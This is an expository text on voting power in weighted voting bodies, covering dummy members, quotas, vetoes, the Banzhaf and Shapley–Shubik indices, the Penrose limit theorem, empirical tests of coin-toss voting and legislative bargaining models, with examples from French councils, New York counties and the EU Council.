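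A member that is not a dummy may also have very little power. French municipalities can form joint councils to run services such as school transport and refuse collection. Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games*, give the seats in one such council, Grand Pontarlier. The town of Pontarlier has 16, Doubs has 3, seven municipalities have 2 each, and Vuillecin has 1. If each municipality's councillors vote together, a proposal needs 18 of the 34 votes, so Vuillecin changes the result only when the others cast exactly 17 votes in favour. That happens only when Pontarlier votes no and all the other municipalities vote yes. Vuillecin is therefore not a dummy, but it is pivotal in only one of the 512 ways the others can vote.

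### Moving the quota

Macmillan's textbook also discusses a body with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The table shows how often each member is pivotal across the eight ways the other three can vote, for every quota from a simple majority to unanimity.

| Quota | Weight 8 | Weight 4 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
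| 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The largest member loses influence steadily as the quota rises. The smallest member is a dummy at every even quota and pivotal in exactly one coalition at every odd quota, because the others can form every even total but no odd one. The member with 2 votes is a dummy at a quota of 12, because the members with 8 and 4 votes must both agree and need nobody else. A higher quota therefore does not reliably help or hurt a small member. For example, the member with 1 vote has as much influence as the member with 4 at a quota of 9, but none at a quota of 10.

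In every row, at least two members have equal power. Béal and colleagues prove that this is true of any body of three or four members with different weights, whatever the quota. They also examine a former council in Normandy in which three municipalities had 7, 5 and 3 seats. Under the actual quota of 8, any two could pass a proposal, so all three had equal power. At 9 or 10, the municipality with 7 seats would have had a veto, and the other two would still have been equal. At 11 or 12, the municipality with 3 seats would have been a dummy, and from 13 upwards all three would have been equal again.

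In larger bodies, a small change in the quota usually matters less. The Council of the European Union now has 27 members, and most of its decisions need the support of 15 states with at least 65% of the Union's population. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) calculates the Shapley–Shubik index for population thresholds from 51% to 80% and for requirements of 11 to 20 states. Countries with about 4% of the population, such as the Netherlands and Romania, had nearly the same power throughout.

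The requirement for a minimum number of states works like the one that gave Luxembourg influence in 1958. It counts every state equally, so raising it favours small countries. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed thresholds of 60% for both states and population, which would require 17 states. Petróczy and Csató find that this would strongly favour small countries and make proposals much harder to pass.

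They also find that other thresholds would raise the share of possible coalitions that can pass a proposal from 13.2% to 20.8% without changing any country's index by more than 3.5% of its present value. The designers of a 27-member body can thus adjust how easily it acts almost separately from how it distributes influence, whereas in the Council of 1958, changing the quota by one vote affected both.

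### Vetoes and unanimity

A veto guarantees a small member some influence, but a small member has a veto only with a very high quota. A member with a share w of the votes has a veto if the other members' combined share, 1 − w, is less than the quota. A member with 20% of the votes therefore has a veto at any quota above 80%, and a member with 1% needs a quota above 99%. Luxembourg, with one of the 17 votes, would have needed a quota of 17.

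*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) notes that every member has a veto when the quota is the total weight. The same is true at any quota greater than the total minus the smallest weight. Only the coalition of all members can then win, so the weights no longer matter. With n members, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/n and an absolute Banzhaf measure of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Unanimity gives the six states equal power but makes proposals much harder to pass. Under the 12-vote rule, 14 of the 64 ways the states could vote passed a proposal. Under unanimity, only one does. Luxembourg's absolute measure rises from zero to 1/32, while Belgium's falls from 6/32 to 1/32. A veto lets a small member block changes it dislikes but barely helps it bring about changes it wants. In Coleman's terms, Luxembourg's power to prevent action becomes 1, because it can stop any proposal that would otherwise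 pass. Its power to initiate action is only 1/63, because it could reverse just one of the 63 votes that fail, the one in which every other state votes yes.

At quotas between simple majority and unanimity, a member's number of votes, possession of a veto and measured power can indicate different levels of influence. In Ontario County, Victor has a veto only at the higher quotas. To match the town's Banzhaf share to its population share, de Raaij and colleagues had to give it 13.2% of the votes under simple majority, 13.7% at a quota of three fifths, 14.9% at two thirds and 26.5% at three quarters.

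The next largest town, Farmington, has 11.6% of the votes under the last set of weights and a Banzhaf share of 12.6%. Victor has a veto and more than twice as many votes, but its Banzhaf share is only 14.1%.

Other counties show the same result as Ontario County. De Raaij and colleagues repeated the calculation at a quota of three quarters for all 16 New York counties that use weighted voting. In seven of them, the largest member received a veto that it would not have had if weights were proportional to population.

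The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, shows the same effect for a large member, and nobody chose its weights to match a power index. For decisions that need 85% of the votes, de Raaij and colleagues cite Leech's finding that the United States had 17.5% of the votes but only 6.5% of the Banzhaf power. It could still block any such decision, because the other members had only 82.5% of the votes, but a reader who saw only the 6.5% figure would probably not guess that it had a veto. Leech estimated that the United States would need 67.5% of the votes for its Banzhaf share to reach 17.5%.

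The mismatch can be even larger. Suppose a proposal needs three quarters of the votes, one member has half of them, and 10,000 small members share the rest equally. The large member has a veto, and if everyone votes by coin toss, it is pivotal about half the time. Each small member is pivotal only about 0.4% of the time, but these probabilities add up to about 40, so the large member's Banzhaf share is only about 1%. If the quota falls to 74%, the large member's yes vote almost always passes the proposal, and its share rises to about 99%. De Raaij and colleagues use bodies like the first example to prove that, at any quota above one half, a member with a veto can have an arbitrarily small Banzhaf share.

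### How common are dummies?

In *On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*, Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013) found a "surprisingly high" probability that a body with few members has a dummy with a positive weight. Cases like Luxembourg and Nassau County therefore need not be the result of unusually careless design.

With three members and no dictator, the smallest member is a dummy exactly when each of the other two has a veto and it does not. The other two can then pass a proposal together, but neither can pass one with only the smallest member's help. So exactly two of the three members must have a share above 1 − q.

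Now suppose that every way of dividing the votes among the three is equally likely. The chance that two particular members both have a share above a is (1 − 2a)², and the chance that all three do is (1 − 3a)², or zero if a is more than one third. There are three possible pairs, and the chance of a dictator is 3(1 − q)². Setting a = 1 − q and leaving out the bodies with a dictator gives the chance of a dummy:

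3 × [(2q − 1)² − (3q − 2)²] / [1 − 3(1 − q)²]

For quotas below two thirds, the term (3q − 2)² drops out.

| Quota | Chance of a dummy among three members, without a dictator |
|---|---|
| Just over 50% | Almost 0 |
| 60% | 23% |
| Two thirds | 50% |
| 75% | 69% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 0 |

The smallest of three members is not a dummy under simple majority or unanimity. The risk of being one is highest under the quotas that people often choose for important decisions. With a quota of two thirds, half of all such three-member bodies contain a dummy, and with a quota of three quarters, more than two thirds of them do.

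Under simple majority, a body without a dictator can have a dummy only if it has at least four members. With four, the smallest member is a dummy whenever the two middle members together have more votes than the largest and smallest together. If every division of the votes is equally likely, this is true of exactly half of these four-member bodies.

Real weights usually follow population, investment or election results rather than being random, and people who know about dummies can avoid creating them. But a designer who picks reasonable-looking weights for three or four members without checking them has a good chance of leaving one member with no influence.

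### Why finding a dummy can be hard

Finding dummies is, in principle, much harder than finding veto members. Aziz notes that Matsui and Matsui proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that found dummies quickly in every case could also be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method.

It can be hard to tell whether a member is a dummy, even when it has only 1 vote. Suppose the others have 2t votes in total, so that a simple majority is t + 1. The small member is pivotal only when the others' yes votes add up to exactly t, which means that they are evenly split. It is therefore a dummy if and only if the others cannot be divided into two groups with equal votes. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided like this is the partition problem, a classic hard problem in computer science.

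You can prove that a member is not a dummy by naming one combination of the others whose total weight falls in the member's pivot interval, but to prove that it is a dummy you have to rule out every combination. With 50 other members, there are about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) combinations.

In practice, small whole-number weights make the task easy, because only the totals matter and many combinations share the same total. One can start with the total 0 and add the other members one at a time, listing each existing total both with and without the new member's votes. For Luxembourg, the three large states give 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the two smaller ones fill in the remaining even numbers up to 16, so the list does not include 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would be decisive. If 50 members have 1,000 votes between them, the list never has more than 1,001 entries, so the calculation takes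 about 50,000 steps. Counting the ways to form each total also gives the absolute Banzhaf measure.

The method loses its advantage when the weights are so large and irregular that few totals coincide. Ontario County's weights add up to 100,000, but it has only 21 members, so checking all 1,048,576 combinations of the 20 members other than the one being tested is just as easy. The hard cases have many members and weights with many digits, and real voting bodies seldom have both.

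A common shortcut for large bodies is to simulate thousands of random votes and count how often a member is pivotal. This gives good estimates for influential members, but it cannot reliably distinguish a dummy from a member with very little power. Vuillecin, which is pivotal in one case out of 512, has about a 14% chance of never being pivotal in a sample of 1,000 random votes. De Raaij and colleagues note that even estimating a member's power to within a fixed factor is intractable in general. Any such estimate would have to be zero for dummies and positive for everyone else, so it would also identify the dummies.

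It is easy to tell whether a member would be a dummy under *some* quota, even when it is hard to tell for a particular one. The test is whether some heavier member has more votes than all the members lighter than itself combined. If the quota is set equal to that heavier member's weight, it can pass a proposal alone, as can anyone at least as heavy. The lighter members can't reach the quota even if they all vote yes, so they are all dummies.

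That quota may be less than half the votes, which would be a strange rule. But if so, replacing the quota q with the total plus 1 minus q gives a quota above half with the same dummies, because it exchanges the number of votes needed to pass a proposal with the number needed to block one. If no heavier member outweighs all the members lighter than itself combined, the gaps between the totals the others can form are too small to contain the member's pivot interval, so no quota can make the member a dummy.

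With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each member outweighs all the lighter ones together, so some quota can make a dummy of any member except the largest. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* analyses weights of this kind, which mathematicians call super-increasing. In the Council of 1958, Belgium had 2 votes and Luxembourg had 1. Quotas of 2 and 16, among others, would have made Luxembourg a dummy. No quota could have made Belgium one, because the only heavier states had 4 votes each, fewer than the 5 that the Benelux countries had together.

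## Does influence become proportional to weight when there are many members?

In a small body, the other members' yes votes can add up to only a few totals, and the gaps between those totals create dummies and sudden jumps in power. Each extra member doubles the number of combinations, so the gaps should fill. In 1952 Penrose claimed that influence becomes proportional to weight as the number of members grows without limit, if existing members keep their votes and the quota stays at half the total. A member with three times another's votes should then end up with three times its chance of being pivotal. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, point out that Penrose only outlined an argument and that the claim fails without further conditions.

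### Penrose's approximation

The argument uses the coin-toss model. On average the others' yes votes add up to half their combined weight, and with many members the possible totals form a bell curve around that average. The spread of the curve (its standard deviation) is half the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under simple majority a member's pivot interval sits at the top of the curve, where it is almost flat. The chance of landing in the interval is then roughly the height of the curve times the length of the interval, which is the member's weight:

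β′ᵢ ≈ wᵢ × √(2 / (π Σw²))

Here Σw² is the sum of all members' squared weights. Only wᵢ differs from member to member, so power is proportional to weight. For 101 members with one vote each, the formula gives a 7.94% chance of being pivotal, and the exact figure is 7.96%.

Lindner and Machover's refined version leaves the member's own squared weight out of the sum, which gives large members slightly more than a proportional share. A quota slightly above one half can offset this. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Słomczyński and Życzkowski on the quota that best matches Banzhaf shares to weights. That quota is a little above one half and gets closer to it as members join.

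The approximation fails when one member has a large share of the total weight. In Grand Pontarlier, where the town has 16 of the 34 seats, the formula gives Vuillecin a 4.7% chance of being pivotal, but the true chance is one in 512, or 0.2%. Penrose therefore assumed that each member's weight is small compared with the total.

That assumption is not enough. In the earlier example of one member with 1 vote among members with 2, under simple majority, the small member is a dummy when the number of 2s is odd and has the same power as the rest when it is even. The ratio of its power to another member's therefore jumps between 0 and 1 forever and never approaches one half. (De Raaij and colleagues appear to have swapped the two cases. They make the small member a dummy whenever the total number of members is odd, yet in [3; 1, 2, 2] it decides every time the other two disagree.)

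Lindner and Machover proved Penrose's claim for the Banzhaf index under certain conditions. They assumed that the quota is one half, the weights are whole numbers from a finite list, and the weights that keep recurring have no common divisor greater than 1. This example fails the last condition because only the weight 2 recurs. If members with 1 vote also kept joining, the other members could form both odd and even totals, and the ratio would approach one half.

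A proof already existed for the Shapley–Shubik index, covering any fixed quota strictly between zero and the total weight. *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value* (Neyman, 1988) restates the result. The sum of the absolute differences between each member's index and its share of the weight can be made as small as one likes by making the largest weight small enough compared with both the quota and the total weight minus the quota.

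This theorem needs no condition on divisors, but it implies very little about any single small member. In the example with weights 1, 2, 2, 2, ..., the member with 1 vote still alternates between an index of zero and the same index as everyone else. The theorem holds because that member's share is a negligible part of the sum. To get a result about individuals, Lindner and Machover had to assume that the members with any given weight together keep a fixed portion of the total, so their result doesn't cover a lone member with an unusually small weight.

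In ordinary cases, influence is roughly proportional to weight even with fairly few members. Lindner and Machover looked at the voting rule the Treaty of Nice set for a European Union of 27 states. Every state's Banzhaf share was within 10% of its share of the weight, and its Shapley–Shubik index was within 5%. Under an alternative rule with a quota closer to one half, the Banzhaf shares were within 1%.

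### What happens at higher quotas

Lindner and Machover conjectured that the limit holds almost always, at any quota and for both indices. Chang, Chua and Machover (2006), in *LS Penrose's limit theorem: Tests by simulation*, found support for this at every quota below 100% for the Shapley–Shubik index, but only at 50% for the Banzhaf index. Lindner and Owen (2007), in *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold*, then proved with counterexamples that Banzhaf power need not become proportional to weight at other quotas. Nobody knew what the ratios tended to instead until de Raaij and colleagues found a formula in 2026.

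For coin-toss voters, their theorem implies that the power of a member with weight w becomes proportional to

(rʷ − 1) / (rʷ + 1)

The number r describes how steeply the bell curve falls at the quota, where each extra yes vote makes a total r times less likely. It depends on the quota and the mix of weights. It is the value for which the average of w × rʷ / (1 + rʷ) over all members equals the quota (as a share of the total) times the average weight. At simple majority the curve is flat and r is 1, so the expression has to be read as a limit, which gives Penrose's proportional powers. As r grows, the expression approaches 1 for every weight, so the members' powers become equal.

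The table shows the formula's results for a very large body in which two thirds of the members have 1 vote each and one third have 2. De Raaij and colleagues report the ratio at 80%; the other rows are calculated from their formula.

| Quota | r | Power of a member with 2 votes, relative to a member with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| Two thirds | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| 75% | 2.13 | 1.77 |
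| 80% | 2.64 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 5.12 | 1.38 |
| Approaching 100% | no upper limit | approaches 1 |

Small members gain relative to large ones under a high quota because proposals that pass usually have few or no spare votes. With an 80% quota in this body, about 62% of the proposals that pass have exactly the votes they need. Any supporter could have blocked one of these proposals, whether that member had 1 vote or 2. Under simple majority, passing with no spare votes and passing with one are about equally common, so a member with 2 votes can overturn about twice as many results as a member with 1.

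De Raaij and colleagues also prove that, for coin-toss voters, the power of a small member relative to a large one is lowest at a quota of exactly one half and rises as the quota moves away from one half in either direction. Even under simple majority, then, small members get their proportional share. This explains why Victor has such a large weight in Ontario County, since its power would otherwise lag behind its population.

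For the formula to apply, the weights must again be whole numbers below some ceiling, the weights that keep recurring must have no common divisor greater than 1, and the proportion of members with each weight must approach a limit. At 80%, the ratio is 1.66 when one third of the members have 2 votes and 1.75 when two thirds do. De Raaij and colleagues describe a body that grows in ever longer blocks, alternating between these two mixes, so the ratio swings between the two values and has no limit.

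While the shares become more equal, every member's chance of being pivotal falls sharply. If 1,001 members have one vote each and vote by coin toss, a member is pivotal 2.5% of the time under simple majority. With a two-thirds quota, a member is pivotal only when exactly 667 of the other 1,000 vote yes, which has a probability of about one in 2 × 10²⁶. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) proves that for members with equal weights and any fixed quota above one half, the chance that a proposal passes under coin-toss voting goes "extremely fast to zero" as the body grows. A small member can then have a larger share of the total influence but almost no chance of being pivotal.

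This does not happen when the members share one unknown probability of voting yes, as in the model behind the Shapley–Shubik index. Every number of yes votes is then equally likely, so about a third of proposals reach a quota of two thirds, however large the body. The same study finds that under simple majority, a member of a large body of this kind is on the winning side about three quarters of the time, although its own vote hardly ever changes the outcome. If members vote by coin toss instead, that share falls towards one half, the same as for a dummy.

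The "adaptive" index of de Raaij and colleagues avoids the problem in another way, by assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the quota. Totals near the quota are then the most likely, and the curve is flat there, so power becomes proportional to weight at every quota. They prove that no other index in which members vote independently, all with the same probability of voting yes, achieves this for every quota and every suitable list of weights. The proof does not show whether members really become more likely to vote yes when the quota rises.

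### One large member and many tiny ones

In all these results, each member's share of the weight shrinks towards zero. A company with one big shareholder and thousands of small ones is different, because the big shareholder's block stays the same size however finely the rest is divided. *Values of Large Games II*, by John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley, analyses such bodies, where a few major members face an "ocean" of individually insignificant ones. A companion paper, *Values of Large Games, I*, proves that the major members' Shapley–Shubik indices approach a limit as the minor members' weights get smaller. The limits for the minor members were harder to find, and Neyman says that even the case with no major members was an open problem for many years.

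Suppose one member has 40% of the votes, tiny members share the other 60%, and a simple majority decides. In a random order of joining, the large member is equally likely to arrive at any point among the tiny members. It is pivotal if the tiny members ahead of it have at least 10% of all the votes, so that its 40% completes a majority, but less than 50%, so that there isn't a majority already. These limits are one sixth and five sixths of the tiny members' combined votes, so the large member's Shapley–Shubik index is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3, which is also 0.4/0.6.

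The result is very different if members vote by coin toss. Almost exactly half of the small members vote yes, so their yes votes make up about 30% of all the votes. That is the middle of the large member's pivot interval, so the large member decides nearly every vote. If 600 small members have one vote each and one member has 400, a small member is pivotal with a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁴, and the large member's Banzhaf share is practically 100%.

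As with Sun Life's largest shareholder, the gap comes from whether the small members are assumed to vote independently or to share one unknown probability of voting yes. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, describes the same difference using the order in which members join. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a member expects that it could arrive at any point in the order, whereas under the Banzhaf measure, each member expects to arrive exactly in the middle, with half of the small members ahead of it. Weber considers the Banzhaf assumption incoherent because the members cannot all be in the middle.

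Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a single large member with a share a below one half has an index of a/(1 − a) at simple majority, which is never more than twice its share of the votes. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, by Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, proves that similar small constant bounds hold in general when several large members face small ones with one vote each, and that the Banzhaf index has no such bound. A shareholder with 1% of the votes who faces a million equal small holders has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1.01%, but its Banzhaf share is practically 100%.

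When there are several large members, the Banzhaf shares can also jump. In one of Weber's examples, the quota is 55, three members have 40, 30 and 20 votes, and an ocean of tiny members has the remaining 10. The ocean reliably supplies about 5 votes, so the large members need 50 between them. The second and third have exactly 50, so whether they can win together depends on the last few votes in the ocean. This makes the tiny members pivotal often enough for their combined Banzhaf share to approach 100%. If the first member takes a tiny amount of weight from the ocean, the three large members' shares become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If it gives a tiny amount away, they become 1/3 each, so the first member can raise its share from almost nothing to a third by giving up votes.

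Weber takes this as a reason to use only the Shapley–Shubik index, but it seems a better argument against rescaling. At the critical point the three members' absolute Banzhaf measures are 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8, halfway between their values on either side. Their shares vanish only because the tiny members add so much to the sum used for rescaling, as in the earlier body with 10,000 small members. Rescaling also limits which distributions of power a designer can achieve. *Approximating power by weights* (2018) cites a result by Alon and Edelman that some distributions concentrated on a few members are hard to approximate with the Banzhaf index under any voting rule.

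Power becomes proportional to weight in large bodies under Penrose's limit, but not in the ocean results. Leech's *Power indices in large voting bodies* reconciles the two by counting members differently. The "effective number" of members, which political scientists also use to count parties, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For 30 equal members it is 30. With one member at 40% it can never exceed 1/0.16 = 6.25, however many others hold the rest. Leech shows that both indices generally approach proportionality as the effective number grows, but a large member in an ocean keeps that number below a fixed limit.

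### How small can a member be and still decide something?

Penrose's formula also gives an estimate for a member whose share is far smaller than anyone else's. The figures that follow are calculations from the formula and do not come from a published study. Let the member have a share ε of the votes, and let n other members have similar but unequal weights, so that each holds about 1/n. The sum of squared shares is then about 1/n, and under simple majority the chance that the tiny member is pivotal is about

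√(2/π) × √n × ε ≈ 0.8 × √n × ε

The others can divide into yes and no in 2ⁿ ways, so the expected number of divisions in which the tiny member is pivotal is 2ⁿ times this chance. For a share of one trillionth (ε = 10⁻¹²), the results are:

| Other members | Ways they can divide | Chance of being pivotal | Expected number of pivotal divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.000004 |
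| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.005 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 6,400 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁹ |

With 30 other members the tiny member is almost certainly a dummy. The expected number of divisions in which it is pivotal, 0.005, is an average over the many weights that the others might have. In any particular body the number is whole, so it must be zero in at least 199 out of 200 cases. In the remaining cases the member is pivotal at least once, which makes its absolute Banzhaf measure at least 1/2³⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its Shapley–Shubik index at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both are hundreds of times its share of the votes, which is a trillionth, so no body with 31 members can give it power in proportion to its weight.

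Boratyn and colleagues cite Jelnov and Tauman's theorem that, if every division of the votes is equally likely, the expected ratio of a member's Shapley–Shubik index to its weight approaches 1 as the number of members grows. An average like this can be close to proportional to weight even when nearly every member with a very small weight is a dummy.

The expected number of pivotal divisions passes 1 at around 38 other members and is about 5.5 at 40. The tiny member is then probably not a dummy, but it decides only about five votes in a trillion. Going from 30 to 100 other members multiplies the expected number of pivotal divisions by more than 10²¹ but less than doubles the chance of deciding a given vote. That chance would come close to one in a million only with about a trillion other members, and the tiny member would then be no smaller than the rest.

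Ordinary small members reach the first threshold much sooner. Boratyn and colleagues calculate that if n members divide the votes at random, the smallest has an average share of about 1/n². In a body of ten that is 1%, and by Penrose's formula such a member would be pivotal in about nine of the 512 ways the others can vote. Dummies with typical small weights therefore occur mostly in small bodies. In a body of 30, a member can be a dummy only if its weight is extraordinarily small or the other weights are unusually regular.

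The estimate depends on the other members' weights being irregular enough. If they are almost identical, the possible totals bunch around multiples of the average weight, with gaps between the bunches. If the number of other members is odd, the tiny member's pivot interval then falls into a gap, and the tiny member is a dummy however many others there are. With 30 others, weights that typically differ from the average by about a fifth are enough to merge the bunches. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* studies this bunching in parliaments where each voter picks a party at random, which gives the parties nearly equal weights. If the quota is well away from any multiple of the average weight, all parties very probably have exactly the same Shapley–Shubik index. If the quota is a small multiple of the average, the weakest party's expected index is about half of an equal share.

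One large member changes the estimate far more. Suppose a member with 40% of the votes joins the 40 others, who now share the remaining 60%. For the tiny member to be pivotal, the 40 must cast almost exactly 10% of all the votes in favour if the large member votes yes, or 50% if it votes no. About 7 or about 33 of the 40 would have to vote yes, but if they vote by coin toss, the number is usually near 20. The tiny member's chance of being pivotal falls from 5 × 10⁻¹² to less than 10⁻¹⁵, a factor of several thousand. With 30 others the factor is several hundred, and it keeps growing as the number of small members increases.

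Adding the large member doubles the number of possible divisions, but the expected number in which the tiny member is pivotal drops from 5.5 to about 0.002, so the tiny member is again almost certainly a dummy. If the members share an unknown probability of voting yes, the tiny member's average chance of being pivotal falls only from about ε to 0.56ε. But whether it is a dummy depends only on the weights and the quota, and in nearly all of these bodies its power is zero under either index.

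## Do the indices describe influence in real bodies?

The power figures given so far for members that are not dummies depend on assumptions about how people vote or bargain. Researchers have checked those assumptions against election results, coalition governments and laboratory experiments.

### Do people vote like coin tosses?

If every voter tosses a coin, large electorates split almost evenly. A state with a hundred times as many voters as another should have a percentage winning margin a tenth as large. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on every US presidential election from 1960 to 2000 in all fifty states. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to nᵅ, where n is the number of voters. The exponent α would be −0.5 if voters tossed coins and 0 if size made no difference.

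The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so a hundredfold increase in voters only about halves the margin. Gelman and colleagues repeated the test on elections to US state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and on European national elections. In every case, the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

The coin-toss model fails because voters do not decide independently. A recession or a scandal moves many of them in the same direction. California's vote share varies about as much as Vermont's, although California had 38 times as many voters in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its share would vary only about a sixth as much. To confirm this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted each year's results so that the national vote was tied, and assigned the 435 districts to states at random. This removed the national,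 regional and state swings, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value of −0.5.

Swings make it much less likely that one vote decides a large election. If a forecaster expects a tie, with a standard error of three percentage points, the chance that a given vote is decisive among n voters is about 13/n. For 10,000 voters this is 0.13%, compared with 0.8% under coin tosses. For a million voters it is 0.0013%, compared with 0.08%. The coin-toss model overstates the chance by a factor of 6 in the small electorate and 60 in the large one.

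This matters for the design of two-stage systems, in which citizens vote within states and the states then cast weighted votes. If citizens vote as if by coin toss, their chance of deciding their state's result is inversely proportional to only the square root of its population. Citizens of large states then seem to have more power when states have votes in proportion to population, as Banzhaf claimed about the Electoral College. Penrose applied the same reasoning to an international assembly, where he wanted a country with a hundred times the population of another to have only ten times the votes. But Gelman and colleagues find that a citizen's chance of deciding the state's result is almost inversely proportional to the population itself, which makes proportional weights roughly fair.

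Leech had defended the coin toss by arguing that it isn't a forecast. It counts every combination of votes once because every voter has the right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally doesn't require counting all combinations equally. A model in which people in the same area tend to agree can treat every voter alike and still make the chance of a decisive vote fall in proportion to 1/n, 1/√n or anything in between. They don't object to *a priori* rules, but expect such a rule to be right on average. That seems fair if the rule is meant to give citizens equal chances of deciding an election.

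The same data also don't support the Shapley–Shubik index's assumption that landslides are as likely as close results. De Raaij and colleagues point out that vote shares near one half were more common than extreme ones in the state results.

The evidence mostly concerns citizens within a state, and there is less on members who cast weighted blocks. For the states' blocks in the Electoral College, Gelman and colleagues keep the assumption that votes are coin tosses and find that power is within 10% of proportional to electoral votes. In a body of three, however, a member's power can depend heavily on how often the other two agree. In [51; 49, 49, 2], C decides whenever A and B disagree, which is half the time if they vote by coin toss. If A and B agree on nine proposals out of ten, C decides one in ten. If they oppose each other on everything, C decides every vote. In [51; 60, 39, 1], C never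 decides, however A and B vote.

### What does a vote cost?

Voting weight is an alternative to the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of each member's share of a prize. Someone assembling a coalition can use either one member with 2 votes or two members with 1 vote each, so we might expect the two options to cost the same. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) derived this in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, using a bargaining model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. The members have a dollar to divide. One member is picked at random, with equal probability, to propose a division, and everyone votes on it. If the yes votes reach the quota, the proposal passes and the game ends. Otherwise, a proposer is again picked at random, and the process repeats until a proposal passes.

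A member accepts any offer at least as good as what it expects from continuing. The proposer therefore finds the cheapest partners whose votes reach the quota, offers each exactly what it expects and keeps the rest. Suppose members with 1 vote expect 2 cents and members with 2 votes expect 5. Two smaller members cost 4 cents together, less than one larger member, so proposers avoid the larger members, who then receive fewer offers and expect less. In equilibrium every vote costs the same, and expected payoffs are proportional to weight.

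The result can be far from both indices. In [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the large member has 44% of the votes and expects 44% of the dollar, but its Shapley–Shubik index is 67% and its Banzhaf index is 75%.

Snyder and colleagues use "weight" to mean minimum integer weights, the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions. [51; 49, 49, 2] therefore becomes [2; 1, 1, 1], and each member expects a third of the dollar. A dummy's minimum integer weight is 0. The bargaining theory and the indices both imply that a member's nominal votes can be misleading, but they calculate different things from the list of winning coalitions.

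Because every member is equally likely to propose, the result also fails if the smallest members gain too much from proposing. Let W be the total weight, q the quota and n the number of members. At proportional prices, a proposer with 1 vote buys the other q − 1 votes for 1/W each and keeps (W − q + 1)/W. It proposes with probability 1/n, so its expected gain from proposing is (W − q + 1)/(nW). If W − q + 1 is greater than n, this exceeds its proportional share of 1/W even if nobody else ever makes it an offer. The smallest members then expect more than their share and the largest expect less. Snyder and colleagues prove these results for a body with a continuum of members, which avoids rounding problems, and find the same pattern in small bodies of four to six.

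They also apply the model to the European Council of Ministers.

| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany or Italy, 1958 | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Belgium or the Netherlands, 1958 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Luxembourg, 1958 | 5.9% | 0 | 4.8% |
| Luxembourg, 1973 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

In Snyder and colleagues' model, Luxembourg has a positive expected payoff in 1958 although it is a dummy. It proposes one time in six, pays its partners 5/7 of the dollar and keeps 2/7, so it gets 1/21 (4.8%) on average. This all comes from its own proposals, because no other proposer needs its vote. Snyder and colleagues see an advantage of their model in 1973, when Luxembourg's payoff falls with its share of the votes while its Banzhaf index rises. But the rule that made Luxembourg a dummy covered only proposals from the Commission. Luxembourg had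 no turn at proposing, so the 4.8% describes a different institution.

The published version, *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (2005), again finds payoffs proportional to weight. Its general proof now assumes that members' chances to propose are proportional to their weights, but it covers only bodies made by copying every member of a smaller body the same number of times. Montero's *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* shows that this copying can remove a member's veto. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the first member has a veto and, if the members are patient, gets the whole dollar. With two copies of each member, the body becomes [6; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], and nobody has a veto.

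Montero found the exact condition for proportional payoffs in a body of any size, provided that members propose with probabilities proportional to their weights. Payoffs can be proportional if and only if some random choice among the winning coalitions with the smallest total weight includes every member equally often. In [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], the coalition of the large member and a given small member can be chosen a fifth of the time for each small member, and the coalition of all three small members the remaining two fifths. Every member is then included three fifths of the time.

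No such choice exists in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The member with 1 vote is useful only in a coalition with both 2-vote members, and the member with 3 votes also needs one of them to win. Proposers therefore compete for the 2-vote members but not for the smallest. The member with 1 vote has 12.5% of the weight but expects only 7% of the dollar, while each 2-vote member has 25% and expects 29%.

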